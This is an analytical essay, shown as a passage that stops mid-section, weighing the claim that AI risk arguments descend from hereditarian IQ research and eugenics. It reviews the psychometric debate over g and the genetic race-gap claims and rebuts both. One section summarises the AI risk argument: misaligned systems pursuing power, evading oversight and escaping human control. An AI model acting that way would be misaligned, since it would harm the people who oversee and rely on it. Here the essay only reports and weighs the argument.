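# The charge that AI risk arguments inherit hereditarian thinking about IQ

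## The charge and the argument behind it

People who warn about artificial intelligence often worry that humans could not control a superintelligence, meaning an AI that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains of interest, because it would be so much more intelligent than they are. Some critics object to this comparison. They argue that it treats intelligence as one quantity that every mind has more or less of, and that this picture comes from IQ testing and the eugenics movement, whose leaders used it to rank white, educated men at the top.

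Stephen Cave, who directs the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, made the most careful version of the charge in *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020). He traces the idea that mental ability confers a right to rule from Aristotle, who thought people without reason were slaves by nature, through European colonialism to the American mental testers of the early twentieth century. One present effect of that history, he writes, is that "the equation of intelligence and dominance fosters fears of superintelligence". On this account, people who believe that the cleverer are natural masters will expect a cleverer machine to enslave them.

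Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres made a broader accusation in 2024. Gebru is a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR. Torres is a philosopher and historian who for years belonged to the longtermist movement, which gives great moral weight to the far future. They criticize the goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as an AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. On DAIR's page for their paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they call the thinking behind much of the pursuit of AGI "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century", and they say the eugenicists' racism, classism and ableism are still widespread among the people pursuing it. TESCREAL is an acronym for seven movements, from transhumanism (the project of enhancing humans through technology) to longtermism. In a conversation with Torres in Truthdig's *What's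 Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru recalls that she had expected an indirect connection and was surprised to find "a direct link to eugenics". Ozy Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* questions whether the label is informative.

Linguist Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, put the charge most bluntly in *Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst*, an excerpt from their 2025 book *The AI Con*. They call talk of intelligence, in people or in machines, "race science all the way down". They argue that the idea of superintelligence, like the IQ tradition, depends on the belief that intelligence is a measurable quantity by which one can rank people and machines.

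### The argument under attack

The standard argument for AI risk starts from the premise that companies may build AI systems far more capable than today's, able to carry out long plans and evade oversight. Such a system may be misaligned, which in the simplest sense means that it has goals its makers did not intend. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that it could then pursue ends that no human wants. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so a rational system would tend to seek them whatever its final goal. If it were capable enough, people could not stop it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reduces this to two conditions: the capabilities to undermine human control and a propensity to use them in harmful ways. Where both hold, the result may be loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is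 extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes in loss of control cases where people passively cede control, with no AI system working against them.

Many people doubt the argument for reasons unrelated to IQ. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) discusses two examples. Gallow accepts that some intermediate goals are useful to almost any agent but does not think power is among them. Thorstad examined formal results about power-seeking and concluded that they do not show what they purport to show. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) distinguishes two senses of "misaligned". A system can have goals that people find undesirable without having goals that would lead it to permanently disempower humanity, and the argument requires goals of the second kind. These objections all dispute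 a step in the reasoning, while the charge about IQ concerns where one of the ideas came from, so a person could accept either kind of objection and reject the other.

### The terms of the charge

IQ, short for intelligence quotient, is a score on a set of short mental tests, scaled to show where a person stands among others of the same age. The French psychologist Alfred Binet devised the first test of this kind in 1905 to find children who needed special schooling. According to Cave, he did not design it for fine rankings. American psychologists, chiefly Lewis Terman at Stanford, turned it into a measure of supposedly innate ability.

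Eugenics is the programme of changing a population's inherited traits by influencing who has children. Francis Galton, the English scientist who coined the word, called it "the science of improving stock". Anuja Jaiswal (2025), summarising Gebru and Torres's paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, writes that eugenicists sought both to make the traits they wanted more common and to keep people they judged unfit from passing on their genes. According to BrainFacts' *The Past and Future of the IQ Test*, people in the United States used IQ scores to justify turning away immigrants and sterilising members of racial minorities.

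Race science is the discredited attempt to show that racial groups differ by nature in worth or ability. Its nineteenth-century practitioners measured skulls before mental tests existed. Its present advocates prefer the name "human biodiversity", according to Scientific American's *Silicon Valley Is Reviving the Discredited and Discriminatory Idea of 'Race Science'*.

Hereditarianism is the view that differences in IQ between individuals are largely genetic. Group hereditarianism is the further claim that the average differences between racial groups are also largely genetic, which does not follow from the view about individuals. EBSCO's *Intelligence and race* counts the near identity of human DNA across racial groups as evidence against group hereditarianism. Critics do not always distinguish the two views. Bender and Hanna quote the psychologist Linda Gottfredson on the role of genes in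 IQ differences among individuals, then turn directly to racial hierarchies.

On the scalar view of intelligence, a single quantity ranks all minds from less to more intelligent. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call this the linear model and reject it. They point out that "linear" describes the ranking, not the pace of progress, because a forecaster who plots intelligence rising exponentially still needs one quantity for the vertical axis. The scalar view is also much broader than IQ, which compares a person only with other people, because it must also rank apes, chess programs and machines that nobody has built.

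### Four premises

None of these critics writes the charge out step by step. Assembled from their various statements, it has four premises:

1. AI risk arguments rank minds on one scale.
2. That scale descends from hereditarian IQ research.
3. The hereditarian scale is false or harmful.
4. An origin of that kind discredits any claim built on the idea.

Anyone who accepts all four claims must regard the case for AI risk as discredited. But the claims differ in kind, and a critic with excellent evidence for one may have little for the next.

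Premise 1 is a claim about texts, and it has some support. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* is a standard reference in the field, describing an AI that starts below the human baseline, reaches it, and later matches the combined intellectual capability of all humanity. Those are positions on a scale. But the quotation doesn't show whether Bostrom's argument needs the scale or only uses it as a convenient way of talking. For the rest of the charge to follow, the premise has to mean that the argument needs the scale, because an argument that uses it only as a figure of speech is hardly "built on" it.

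Premise 2 is a historical claim, and "descends" could mean several things in it. An idea can pass from one field to another through a citation, as when an AI paper borrows a definition of intelligence from a defender of IQ hereditarianism, or through shared members or a shared goal. Much of what Gebru and Torres offer concerns a goal. They argue that early twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism and that transhumanists went on to want AGI. If they are right, this explains where the wish to create superior beings came from, but it does not yet show that the standard for comparing an AI with a human came from Galton or Terman. Their remark that the "obsession with IQ can be traced back to first-wave eugenicists", which Jaiswal quotes, bears more directly on that question.

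Cave's own history complicates the idea of a simple line of descent from IQ research to AI risk arguments. Aristotle ranked men, women, slaves and animals by their share of reason more than two thousand years before anyone took an IQ test, so IQ research can't have invented the habit of ranking minds. But Cave adds that this way of thinking was far from dominant for most of the time in between, and that the word "intelligence" came into wide use along with eugenics, so IQ research may have revived and hardened the habit.

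The "or" in premise 3 joins two different faults. A scale is false if what it is supposed to measure doesn't exist, or if its users are wrong about what causes the differences. It is harmful if people do damage with it, which they can also do with an accurate scale. Some cases involve both faults. In 1923 the Princeton psychologist Carl Brigham used the US Army's wartime tests to rank races. He helped bring about stricter immigration laws, and later admitted that his analysis of inherited racial difference had no basis. The harm in such cases comes largely from treating a score as a judgment of the person. Kathryn Paige Harden (2021), a psychologist who studies genetics, writes that eugenicists deliberately created and spread the habit of reading IQ as a hierarchy of superior and inferior persons. In a conversation published as Cave and Cammers-Goodwin (2024), in *Intelligence and the future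 of artificial intelligence*, Cave lists assumptions built into everyday talk, including that some people are more intelligent than others, that this is measurable, and that it matters for what they can or should do. A forecast of what a machine could do may not need the assumption about "should", which a racial hierarchy does need.

The charge depends on premise 4, because the other three premises only give an unflattering history of an idea. Premise 4 turns that history into what philosophers call a debunking argument, an argument that a belief is unjustified because of how people came to hold it. The critics disagree about this step. Cave rejects it even for IQ research, where it would be easiest to take, writing that the ideological use of intelligence by some people "does not impugn the entire psychometric enterprise". If the history does not discredit IQ research itself, it is hard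 to see how the history alone could discredit a claim about machines.

### False, biased or harmful

People who make the charge may mean that the argument for AI risk is false, that its advocates are biased, or that its language does harm. These claims are often made together, so readers can mistake proof of one for proof of all three.

To refute the argument, a critic has to show that such systems will not exist, that they will not be misaligned, or that people will be able to stop them. Bender and Hanna come closest to this when they deny that general intelligence can be measured. If "superintelligence" means a high score on a scale that does not exist, then warnings about superintelligence do not refer to anything. This objection is serious, but it applies only to versions of the argument that depend on the scale.

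Torres and Cave also offer evidence of bias. In Truthdig's *Longtermism and Eugenics*, Torres explains that their earlier article in the same series started from a 1996 email in which Bostrom asserted that Black people are less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. Torres criticizes the movement separately for its ties to people with racist and ableist views and for its intellectual ancestry. Cave makes a gentler argument. He cites the researcher Kate Crawford's observation that the loudest voices on superintelligence are affluent white men, and suggests that men whose position has long rested on a claim to superior intelligence have the most to lose from something smarter.

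Even if all of that is right, whether a misaligned system could evade its overseers depends on the system and the overseers, not on the motives of the people asking. Bias does matter where the case rests on judgement. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, and nobody can check their estimates against a record of past cases, so a reader who learned that the estimators shared a prejudice would have good reason to trust their numbers less. That would not show that the risk is zero. If Gallow and Thorstad are right about power-seeking, the argument is weaker than its advocates think, but its weakness is not evidence about their views on race.

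As for harm, Gebru and Torres contend that AGI developers use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability for what their products already do to marginalised groups. Cave worries that the cult of intelligence helps keep women and Black people out of the technology industry. Both complaints could be correct and the danger still real, because developers can use a true warning to evade accountability. Gebru and Torres themselves argue in their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, that engineers can test a system with a specific application for safety but have no proper way to test an undefined one. That is a reason to worry about AGI that doesn't depend on the history of eugenics.

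The critics also want different things. Cave takes no position on the science of general intelligence and thinks it would be "quixotic" to ask anyone to give up the word, but he wants people who debate AI to notice the values it carries. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) is similarly mild. It draws a parallel between the prejudiced past of IQ testing and current debates about AGI, and concludes that "human-level" intelligence is neither a neutral target nor a single threshold. Gebru and Torres want researchers to drop AGI in favour of systems with a well-defined scope, though they grant that not everyone who works on AGI shares the ideologies they describe. Bender and Hanna consider the project of identifying general intelligence racist and ableist to its core. Proof that IQ tests measure something real would answer Bender and Hanna on an important point but would not affect Cave's argument.

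## General intelligence in psychology and the inference to race

Bender and Hanna treat general intelligence and racial hierarchy as one doctrine. It contains at least four separate claims:

1. Scores on different mental tests correlate.
2. Differences in score between individuals are partly heritable.
3. The gaps in average score between racial groups are genetic.
4. People who score higher deserve more.

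Eugenicists argued as if each claim on this list implied the next. Today almost nobody disputes that the scores correlate. There is good evidence that individual differences are partly heritable, though researchers disagree about how much, and very little evidence that the group gaps are genetic. No test could establish the claim about what people deserve, because it is a moral claim.

### What Spearman found

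A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how well one set of scores predicts another. At 0 there is no relation, and at 1 either score predicts the other perfectly. The English psychologist Charles Spearman, in *General Intelligence* (1904), collected pupils' ranks in classics, French, English and mathematics at a boys' preparatory school. He also tested how finely the boys could tell two musical tones apart, and obtained a ranking of their musical talent. All fifteen correlations among these six measures were positive, from 0.40 (telling tones apart and musical talent) to 0.83 (classics and French). Some of the figures came from only 22 boys, but later researchers kept finding the same pattern. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), reject Spearman's explanation of the pattern but accept that it holds across many tasks and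 populations.

The sizes of the correlations also follow a pattern. If one test reflects a common factor to degree a, another reflects it to degree b, and the two share nothing else, their correlation is a × b. *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) explains that if this is true of every pair, the columns of the correlation table should be multiples of one another. Spearman's table comes close. French correlates with classics 1.24 times as strongly as with English. The same ratio is 1.22 for telling tones apart and 1.24 for music, though only 1.09 for mathematics. Spearman concluded that dissimilar mental activities all draw on some "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)".

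Psychologists call the common factor g, and they extract it from the correlations alone. Suppose there are four tests, every pair correlates at 0.5, and each test is rescaled so that its scores have a variance of 1. The total variance is then 4. The next step is to find the weighted sum of the four scores that varies most from person to person, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. The tests are interchangeable here, so the best weights are equal, at ½ each. The variance of the sum is ¼ × (4 + 12 × 0.5) = 2.5, because it combines four variances of 1 with twelve covariances of 0.5 (six pairs, each counted twice).

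Mathematicians call this sum the first principal component and call 2.5 its eigenvalue. The component accounts for 2.5 of the 4 units of variance, or 62.5%. If the tests were uncorrelated, no such sum could account for more than 25%. Factor analysis proper models only the variance the tests share, so it gives a lower figure for the same table, 50%.

### What could produce the pattern

Whenever all the correlations in a table of test scores are positive, there must be a general factor that correlates positively with every test, whatever produced the scores. The statistician Cosma Shalizi makes this point in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007). He generated a thousand random tables of positive correlations among five imaginary tests, and a single factor accounted for 47% of the variance on average. On real intelligence tests, he writes, g typically accounts for about a third. So a large general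 factor shows little beyond the fact that the correlations are positive, and the 62.5% does not by itself measure the strength of some power in the mind. The positive correlations still need an explanation, and a single faculty is only one possibility.

According to *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009), the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson realised as early as 1914 that the data did not require a general factor. Suppose that the mind contains 1,000 small elements that vary independently from person to person, and that each test score is the sum of a random 500 of them. Any two tests will share about 250 elements. If each element has a variance of 1, each test has a variance of 500 and each pair of tests has a covariance of about 250, so the expected correlation is 250/500, or 0.5.

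Four such tests give the same table and eigenvalue (2.5) as the example above. Yet only about one element in sixteen takes part in all four tests, and no element matters more than any other. Shalizi simulated a version with eleven tests and 2,766 independent abilities. The scores passed a standard check for a single factor, although he had built them without one. He concedes that real intelligence tests fail that check. This simple version of Thomson's model therefore makes g look too strong.

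Few psychologists accepted Thomson's model. Van der Maas and colleagues report the main objections, which come from the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck. Some very narrow tests correlate strongly with g, although the model implies that they should draw on few elements and so correlate weakly. Brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability, where the model would predict a general decline. Tredoux, who sides with Spearman, adds that Thomson assumed the general ability he claimed to do without, because an element that can help with any test is already a small piece of it. This is partly a dispute about words, since a person's total stock of elements would predict performance on every test and could fairly be called general ability. But it would be a total with no single cause, as wealth is. *Measuring mental capacity* reports that the two models are statistically indistinguishable,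 though they have radically different implications for how the brain works.

Van der Maas and colleagues propose that the correlations arise during childhood. In their model, called mutualism, separate mental processes start out uncorrelated and then help one another grow. For instance, better short-term memory helps a child develop strategies, and better strategies make short-term memory more efficient. They compare the mind to a lake. If lakes with better water also had more kinds of plants and animals, a statistician could extract a general factor of lake quality, but a biologist would explain the pattern by how the parts of a lake support one another.

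Each process in the model grows until it reaches a ceiling, which the other processes raise. With four processes, the first settles at x₁ = K₁ + M(x₂ + x₃ + x₄), where K₁ is the level it would reach alone and M is the strength of the others' effect. If the K values vary independently and by the same amount, and M is about 0.16, every pair of processes correlates at 0.5, which again gives the table from the example.

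### The case that g is real

Besides the correlations between tests, defenders of g point out that scores predict things outside the test. *Intelligence* (Neisser, Boodoo and colleagues, 1995), the report of an American Psychological Association task force, gives a correlation of about 0.50 with school grades and 0.55 with years of education completed. Defenders also point out that g hardly depends on the choice of tests. In *Mainstream Science on Intelligence*, a statement with 52 signatories, Gottfredson (1994) maintains that tests made of words and tests made of shapes measure the same intelligence. AI researchers later borrowed the statement's definition of intelligence. *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) describes a wide consensus that abilities form a hierarchy with g at the top and narrower abilities below it.

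The predictions are real, but they do not favour one cause over another, because a person's average score would also be a good predictor if Thomson's elements or the mutualism model were correct. A correlation of 0.50 means that test scores account for a quarter of the variance in grades, which is useful but leaves most of it unexplained. Some demanding skills appear unrelated to the scores. Neisser and colleagues describe a study of expert bettors on harness races, who weighed as many as seven interacting variables in their heads, and how well they did this was unrelated to their IQ.

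Intelligence tests agree partly because of how psychologists design them. Shalizi observes that a new test gains acceptance by correlating with the old ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because Spearman found positive correlations among school marks and the ability to tell musical tones apart a year before Binet's first intelligence test, when nobody could have selected the measures for their agreement.

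Van der Maas and colleagues suggest distinguishing g as a summary of the correlations, which is well established, from g as a single psychological or biological quantity that causes people to do well or badly, which is controversial. Researchers have proposed processing speed, working memory and brain size as that quantity, but have not agreed on any of them. So critics are wrong if they say that IQ tests measure nothing, but defenders have not shown that one quantity in the head produces the scores. In either case, g describes how people in a population differ from one another, so psychologists cannot compute it for a mind considered alone.

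### Gould's objections

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould wrote the best-known attack on this tradition, *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He accused IQ researchers of reification, the mistake of treating an abstraction as a thing, because they treated a mathematical summary as an entity in the head. He also accused them of ranking, or arranging complex variation on a single ascending scale.

To support the charge of reification, Gould drew on the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who had described the same kind of data with several separate abilities, such as memory and verbal comprehension, and no dominant general one. Gould argued that g is not a thing if an equally good mathematical analysis can eliminate it. The usual reply is that Thurstone's abilities correlate with one another, so a general factor reappears at a higher level of the analysis. This answers the mathematical point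 but not the charge of reification, because positive correlations always produce a general factor, whether or not an entity lies behind it.

In 1904 Spearman wrote that "thingness" may be an indispensable crutch for popular thought but has no place in strict natural science, and he left the nature of the common function for later research. By 1927, however, he was describing g as a kind of mental energy. Gould's charge is fair to the later Spearman and to anyone who shares that view, but it does not apply to psychologists who use g only as an index.

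The ranking charge is harder to assess, because any measurement ranks people on something. A doctor who measures height puts patients in order without claiming that tall people are better. Defenders say the same of IQ, and Gottfredson's statement explicitly excludes creativity, character and personality from what the tests measure. The objection is stronger when people treat an IQ score as a measure of a person's whole intellect. An essay in The New York Review of Books, for example, argues that one number is not enough to describe all the different things that go into intelligence. Its author still thought that genes very probably influence intellectual differences, so a person can reject the single number and accept heritability.

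Some of Gould's opponents attacked his politics instead, which has no bearing on whether g is a real thing. Davis (1983), in *Neo-Lysenkoism, IQ, and the Press*, complained that *The New York Review of Books* had chosen a biased reviewer for Gould's book, the geneticist Richard Lewontin, who had taught a course with Gould on the dangers of applying biology to society. Davis also noted that Lewontin himself thought Gould had overemphasized racism.

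### Heritability within a group

Heritability is the share of a trait's variation that is associated with genetic differences, within one population and one range of environments. *Genes, culture, and scientific racism* (Lala and Feldman, 2024) gives the formula H² = V_G / V_P, where V_P is the total variance of the trait and V_G is the genetic part. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15, so their variance is 225. If genetic differences account for 135 of that, the heritability is 0.6. The ratio describes differences between people, so it does not mean that genes supply 60% of anyone's intelligence.

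Heritability can change even if genes don't. If every child grew up in the same environment, heritability would rise to 1, because only genetic differences would remain. In *Missing Heritability Revisited*, Turkheimer warns against the common habit of talking about "the" heritability of intelligence as if it were a biological constant.

Most high estimates of the heritability of IQ come from comparing relatives, especially twins. Neisser and colleagues put it at about 0.45 for children and 0.75 for adults. But parents pass on habits and knowledge as well as genes, and Lala and Feldman recount how early models of cultural inheritance made heritability look high even with no genetic transmission.

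Researchers can also estimate heritability directly from DNA, and for behavioural traits these estimates have often been far lower. Astral Codex Ten's *Missing Heritability* quotes the geneticist Sasha Gusev on teacher-reported attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which twin studies gave a heritability of 69% and a DNA-based method gave 5%. Specialists still disagree about how much of the gap arises because twin studies overstate the role of genes and how much because DNA methods miss many of the relevant variants. Predicting individual outcomes from DNA is harder still. In The Infinitesimal's *No, heritability will not tell you anything about education policy*, Gusev reports that genetic scores predict educational achievement weakly, partly by picking up differences in environment, and that a child's early grades predict later ones much better. The dispute is over how heritable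 IQ is, since, as Shalizi remarks, nobody maintains that its heritability is always exactly zero.

### Why it does not explain a gap between groups

In 1969 Jensen published an article that started the modern argument over race and IQ. According to *Echoes of the Past* (Feldman 2014), Jensen put the heritability of IQ at about 80% and called it a "not unreasonable hypothesis" that genes were strongly implicated in the IQ gap between Black and white Americans. He inferred that educational programmes for lower-scoring communities could not succeed.

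Lewontin answered in 1970 with an example about seeds. A farmer sows one handful of genetically varied seed in a field with good fertiliser and another handful from the same bag in a field that lacks key nutrients. Conditions within each field are uniform, so all the differences in height within a field are genetic and heritability there is 1. If the plants average 100 centimetres in the good field and 70 in the poor one, the whole gap of 30 centimetres is environmental, because the two handfuls are genetically alike on average. In *Herrnstein's Tricks*, a letter to the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, Lewontin recalled having allowed that IQ might be 100% heritable among white Americans, which would make no difference to the question of race.

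Schraiber and Edge (2024) make the general point that perfect knowledge of heritability within groups provides no information about heritability between them. They add that even a correct estimate of heritability between groups would not show which group had the genetic advantage. A group that scores 15 points lower than another might have a genetic disadvantage of 5 points and an environmental disadvantage of 10, or a genetic advantage of 5 and an environmental disadvantage of 20.

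Hereditarians can reply that the seed example is extreme, and that high heritability within each group does make a genetic explanation of the gap more plausible if the two groups live in much the same conditions. Neisser and colleagues take this argument seriously. They conclude that the answer depends on how different the relevant experiences of Black and white Americans are, and they found no scientific answer to that question. A hereditarian therefore needs separate evidence that the environments are similar, because heritability within each group doesn't measure how much the groups' environments differ.

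### *The Bell Curve* and the 1994 statement

The psychologist Richard Herrnstein and the political scientist Charles Murray made an argument about race and IQ in *The Bell Curve* (1994). The New Republic printed an extract containing this argument, *Race, Genes and I.Q.* (1994), beside a set of articles condemning it. Across 156 American studies, Herrnstein and Murray found an average gap of about 16 IQ points between Black and white Americans. Accounting for income, education and occupation reduced the gap by roughly a third. They denied that biased tests could explain the rest, arguing that the tests did not underpredict how Black Americans performed at school and work, and that the gap was generally larger on the tests that measured g best.

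In *The Bell Curve*, Herrnstein and Murray accepted that a trait can be heritable within groups even when the difference between groups is environmental, and illustrated this with seed corn planted in Iowa and the Mojave Desert. They then calculated how much American environments would have to differ to produce an IQ gap of one standard deviation without any genetic contribution. If IQ is 60% heritable, environment accounts for 40% of the variance, and its standard deviation is √0.4, or about 0.63 of the standard deviation of IQ. The average Black environment would therefore have to be 1/0.63, or 1.58, standard deviations worse than the average white one. That would put it at the sixth percentile of white environments, which they considered far too low to be true. They thought it improbable that genes played no role, but called themselves "resolutely agnostic" about the mix of genes and environment.

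The calculation assumes that whatever separates the two groups also varies among white people, so that one scale can measure both. Racial discrimination does not vary among white people in that way, and Neisser and colleagues object that no index of income and education can capture it. Average test scores in many countries have also risen by about 15 points in two generations, and Herrnstein and Murray agreed that so fast a change must be mostly environmental. By their arithmetic, the average environment of two generations ago would have to lie near the sixth percentile of today's. If environments can differ that much between grandparents and grandchildren, the sixth-percentile figure cannot rule out an environmental gap between groups.

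Other critics attacked different steps in the argument. In *How Heritability Misleads about Race*, the philosopher Ned Block accepts for the sake of argument that IQ tests measure general intelligence, that it matters socially and that it is 60% heritable among white people, but still finds the inference to race fallacious. Shalizi disputes the defence of the tests, arguing that if the groups differed in an underlying ability and the tests measured it without bias, the tests should generally not predict outcomes in the same way for both groups. He also cites an experiment in which the gap disappeared once the researchers controlled for what the test-takers already knew.

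Gottfredson wrote her statement to defend the research against the book's critics, and *The Wall Street Journal* published it in December 1994. It puts the average IQ of white Americans at about 100 and of Black Americans at about 85, with Hispanic Americans roughly midway between them and Jews and East Asians somewhat above 100. The statement is more guarded about causes than its reputation suggests. Gottfredson and her co-signers, including Jensen, wrote that there was no definitive answer to why the groups differed, and that it is wrong to assume that individual and group differences have the same causes. They wrote that most experts believed that environment mattered, "but that genetics could be involved too". Gottfredson had invited 131 researchers to sign. Of the 100 who replied in time, 48 declined, though only seven of those said that the statement did not represent the mainstream.

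The American Psychological Association set up its task force during the same controversy, and three of its eleven members had also signed Gottfredson's statement. Neisser and colleagues agreed with Gottfredson that the tests predict school performance about equally well for Black and white students. They were more hopeful about the gap in scores between the two groups, which had fallen to single digits in several studies of children since 1980, whereas she saw no persuasive evidence that it was closing. They wrote that nobody knew what caused the gap.

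Researchers found little direct evidence for or against a genetic cause of the gap in average IQ between Black and white Americans, and what they found did not support one. A study of children whom American soldiers had fathered in Germany after the Second World War found no average difference in score between those with Black fathers and those with white fathers, though critics have questioned how comparable the two groups were. Other researchers estimated Black Americans' African ancestry from blood groups and found no significant correlation with IQ. Hereditarians could point to expert opinion instead. In a survey from the 1980s that Herrnstein and Murray cite, 45% of the scholars attributed the gap to both genes and environment, and 15% to environment alone. But the Genetics Society of America had resolved in 1976 that there was "no convincing evidence" either way (quoted in Provine 1986).

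Later genetic research has made the hereditarian position harder to defend. Lala and Feldman report that about 93% of human genetic variation lies within populations and only about 4% between continents. They add that even when the many genes influencing a trait can be used to tell groups apart, the groups are not especially likely to differ on that trait. These general findings do not establish what causes the IQ gap, but they remove the main reason for expecting a genetic cause, the belief that races are deeply distinct populations.

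### From scores to what people deserve

Even if the hereditarians were right about everything so far, it would not follow that people with higher scores deserve more, and the best-known hereditarian texts do not claim that they do. Gottfredson acknowledged in her statement that research can never determine a society's goals. Herrnstein and Murray wrote that proof of a genetic gap would give nobody a rational reason to treat any individual differently, although they also used their findings to recommend public policies.

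A test score can be a good reason to give someone a particular job. In 1904 Spearman hoped that examiners would learn how much general intelligence each post required and weigh it against honesty, zeal and force of will. An employer can choose this way and still think the successful candidate is worth no more as a person than the others.

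## The historical links between IQ research and AI risk

Premise 2 of the charge is that the intelligence scale in AI risk arguments descends from hereditarian IQ research. As evidence, critics cite an old argument, some borrowed definitions, several texts, and people who belonged to both movements. Some of this evidence is weaker than the rest, because a person can belong to both movements without bringing the ideas of one into the other.

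### From Aristotle to the Army tests

Cave traces the argument that people with better minds should rule. Plato made an early version of it in the *Republic*, where the ideal ruler is a philosopher with a good memory and a quick mind. This was a radical proposal in a world of monarchs, tyrants and democrats. A generation later, Aristotle used the same idea to defend the existing hierarchy. The argument had little influence for most of the next two thousand years, because Christians valued piety above cleverness and kings claimed their thrones by birth or divine right.

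Cave dates its revival to the seventeenth century and gives two political causes. Republicans who wanted to abolish hereditary rule needed another way of choosing leaders, and Thomas Jefferson later proposed a "natural aristocracy" of virtue and talents. Colonial powers needed a justification for conquest, and they claimed that their technology proved a superior intellect that entitled them to take other people's land. By the nineteenth century, according to Cave, almost every European or North American thinker who wrote about race asserted that white people were cleverer and disagreed only about whether the cause was culture or biology.

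Biological explanations were politically more attractive than cultural ones, because a gap that came from culture might close. In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), Galton tried to show that mental ability was inherited. When Terman published his version of Binet's test in 1916, he predicted that experiments would reveal "enormously significant racial differences in general intelligence". During the First World War, psychologists in Terman's circle tested 1.75 million American recruits. Brigham, who wrote up the results, also created the first SAT, the American college entrance test. Cave writes that Brigham designed it to keep the Ivy League universities mostly white.

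The people who turned Binet's test into a ranking of the population were also active eugenicists, and they wrote openly in their books about what they wanted the scores for. To get from this history of IQ testing to the fear of enslavement by machines, Cave relies on the place of Aristotle's argument in Western culture. He acknowledges that he is assuming the old history still shapes beliefs today, and in support he cites studies in which American students and Dutch teachers associated racial groups with different levels of intelligence. Those studies are evidence of a surviving prejudice, but they do not show that any AI risk writer took an argument from Aristotle or Terman, so the link at this point rests on resemblance.

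Cave's other examples come from fiction, including the *Terminator* films and H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* (1898), where Martians take the place of machines. Wells's novel also suggests a different explanation of the fear. He asked his English readers to imagine the Martians treating them as European settlers had treated the Tasmanians. A reader can learn from colonial history that better-armed newcomers often destroy the people they find, without believing the newcomers were born to rule. Someone who fears a more capable machine may likewise be reasoning from what powerful groups have done.

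Cave claims that the word "intelligence" spread with eugenics, citing the historian John Carson, who says it was rare in English until the late nineteenth century. The concept changed too, because earlier writers had often treated the mind as something everyone has in full, whereas the eugenicists wanted a faculty that some people have more of than others. This matters for premise 2, because anyone who compares a human with a superintelligence also treats intelligence as something that comes in degrees.

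Eugenicists were not the only people who thought of intelligence in that way. Charles Darwin wrote in 1871 that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals was one of degree. The biologist George Romanes published *Animal Intelligence* in 1882, a year before Galton coined "eugenics", and in his next book he arranged minds on a chart of fifty levels, with dogs and apes beside a human child of fifteen months. A scale that runs from animals through humans to machines looks more like Romanes's chart than like an IQ test, which compares only humans. The chart also has a racist background, since Victorian evolutionists commonly placed colonised peoples between apes and Europeans. But it came from the study of evolution, decades before Terman's test.

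### Borrowed definitions

Definitions are easier to trace than attitudes because researchers cite them. In 2023 a Microsoft team published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper on the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-4. In a short note titled *Linda Gottfredson*, Bjarnason points out that the team built the paper on Gottfredson's definition of intelligence, and directs readers to a civil rights group's page about her. The definition, from her 1994 statement, describes a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning from experience.

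The citation is a real link, but the Microsoft team borrowed only a definition. The definition does not mention genes, race or scores, so someone who thinks the racial gap in IQ is entirely environmental could consistently use it. It does include the idea that one general capability underlies reasoning, planning and learning, which is the disputed part of the theory of g. The paper was a report on what GPT-4 could do, so it connects IQ research with AI research, and only indirectly with the argument that AI could escape human control.

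Writers on AI risk often use a definition of intelligence by Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Their 2007 paper *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* lists some seventy definitions, about half of them from psychologists. It includes Gottfredson's definition and Terman's, "the ability to carry on abstract thinking", but also one from Howard Gardner, the psychologist best known for arguing that people have several separate intelligences. Legg and Hutter did draw on psychology, but they were looking for what the definitions had in common, which would tend to leave out whatever was peculiar to Terman. AI researchers still borrow from psychologists, and one group based a 2025 definition of AGI on a psychometric model of human abilities.

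An early critic inside the transhumanist movement, Abbott (2013), complained in *The Specter of Eugenics* that advocates of "Friendly AI", an early name for AI designed to be safe, placed extreme importance on IQ. One of them, Michael Anissimov, had in 2006 cited Gottfredson as giving the best argument for IQ tests. Anissimov was relying directly on a defender of hereditarianism, although on a question about testing people. Abbott also made the much stronger claim that g "forms the theoretical basis for crafting AI", but names no system built on that basis. It is hard to see how an engineer could design a mind from g, which summarises how people differ from one another.

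### From eugenics to the Extropians

Jaiswal explains that Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves. The first began with Galton and declined by the 1970s. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to offer improvements within a single generation, without any control over who had children. They regard transhumanism as part of the second wave and trace it to the English biologist Julian Huxley. Torres calls transhumanism "basically eugenics on steroids" in Tribune's *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025).

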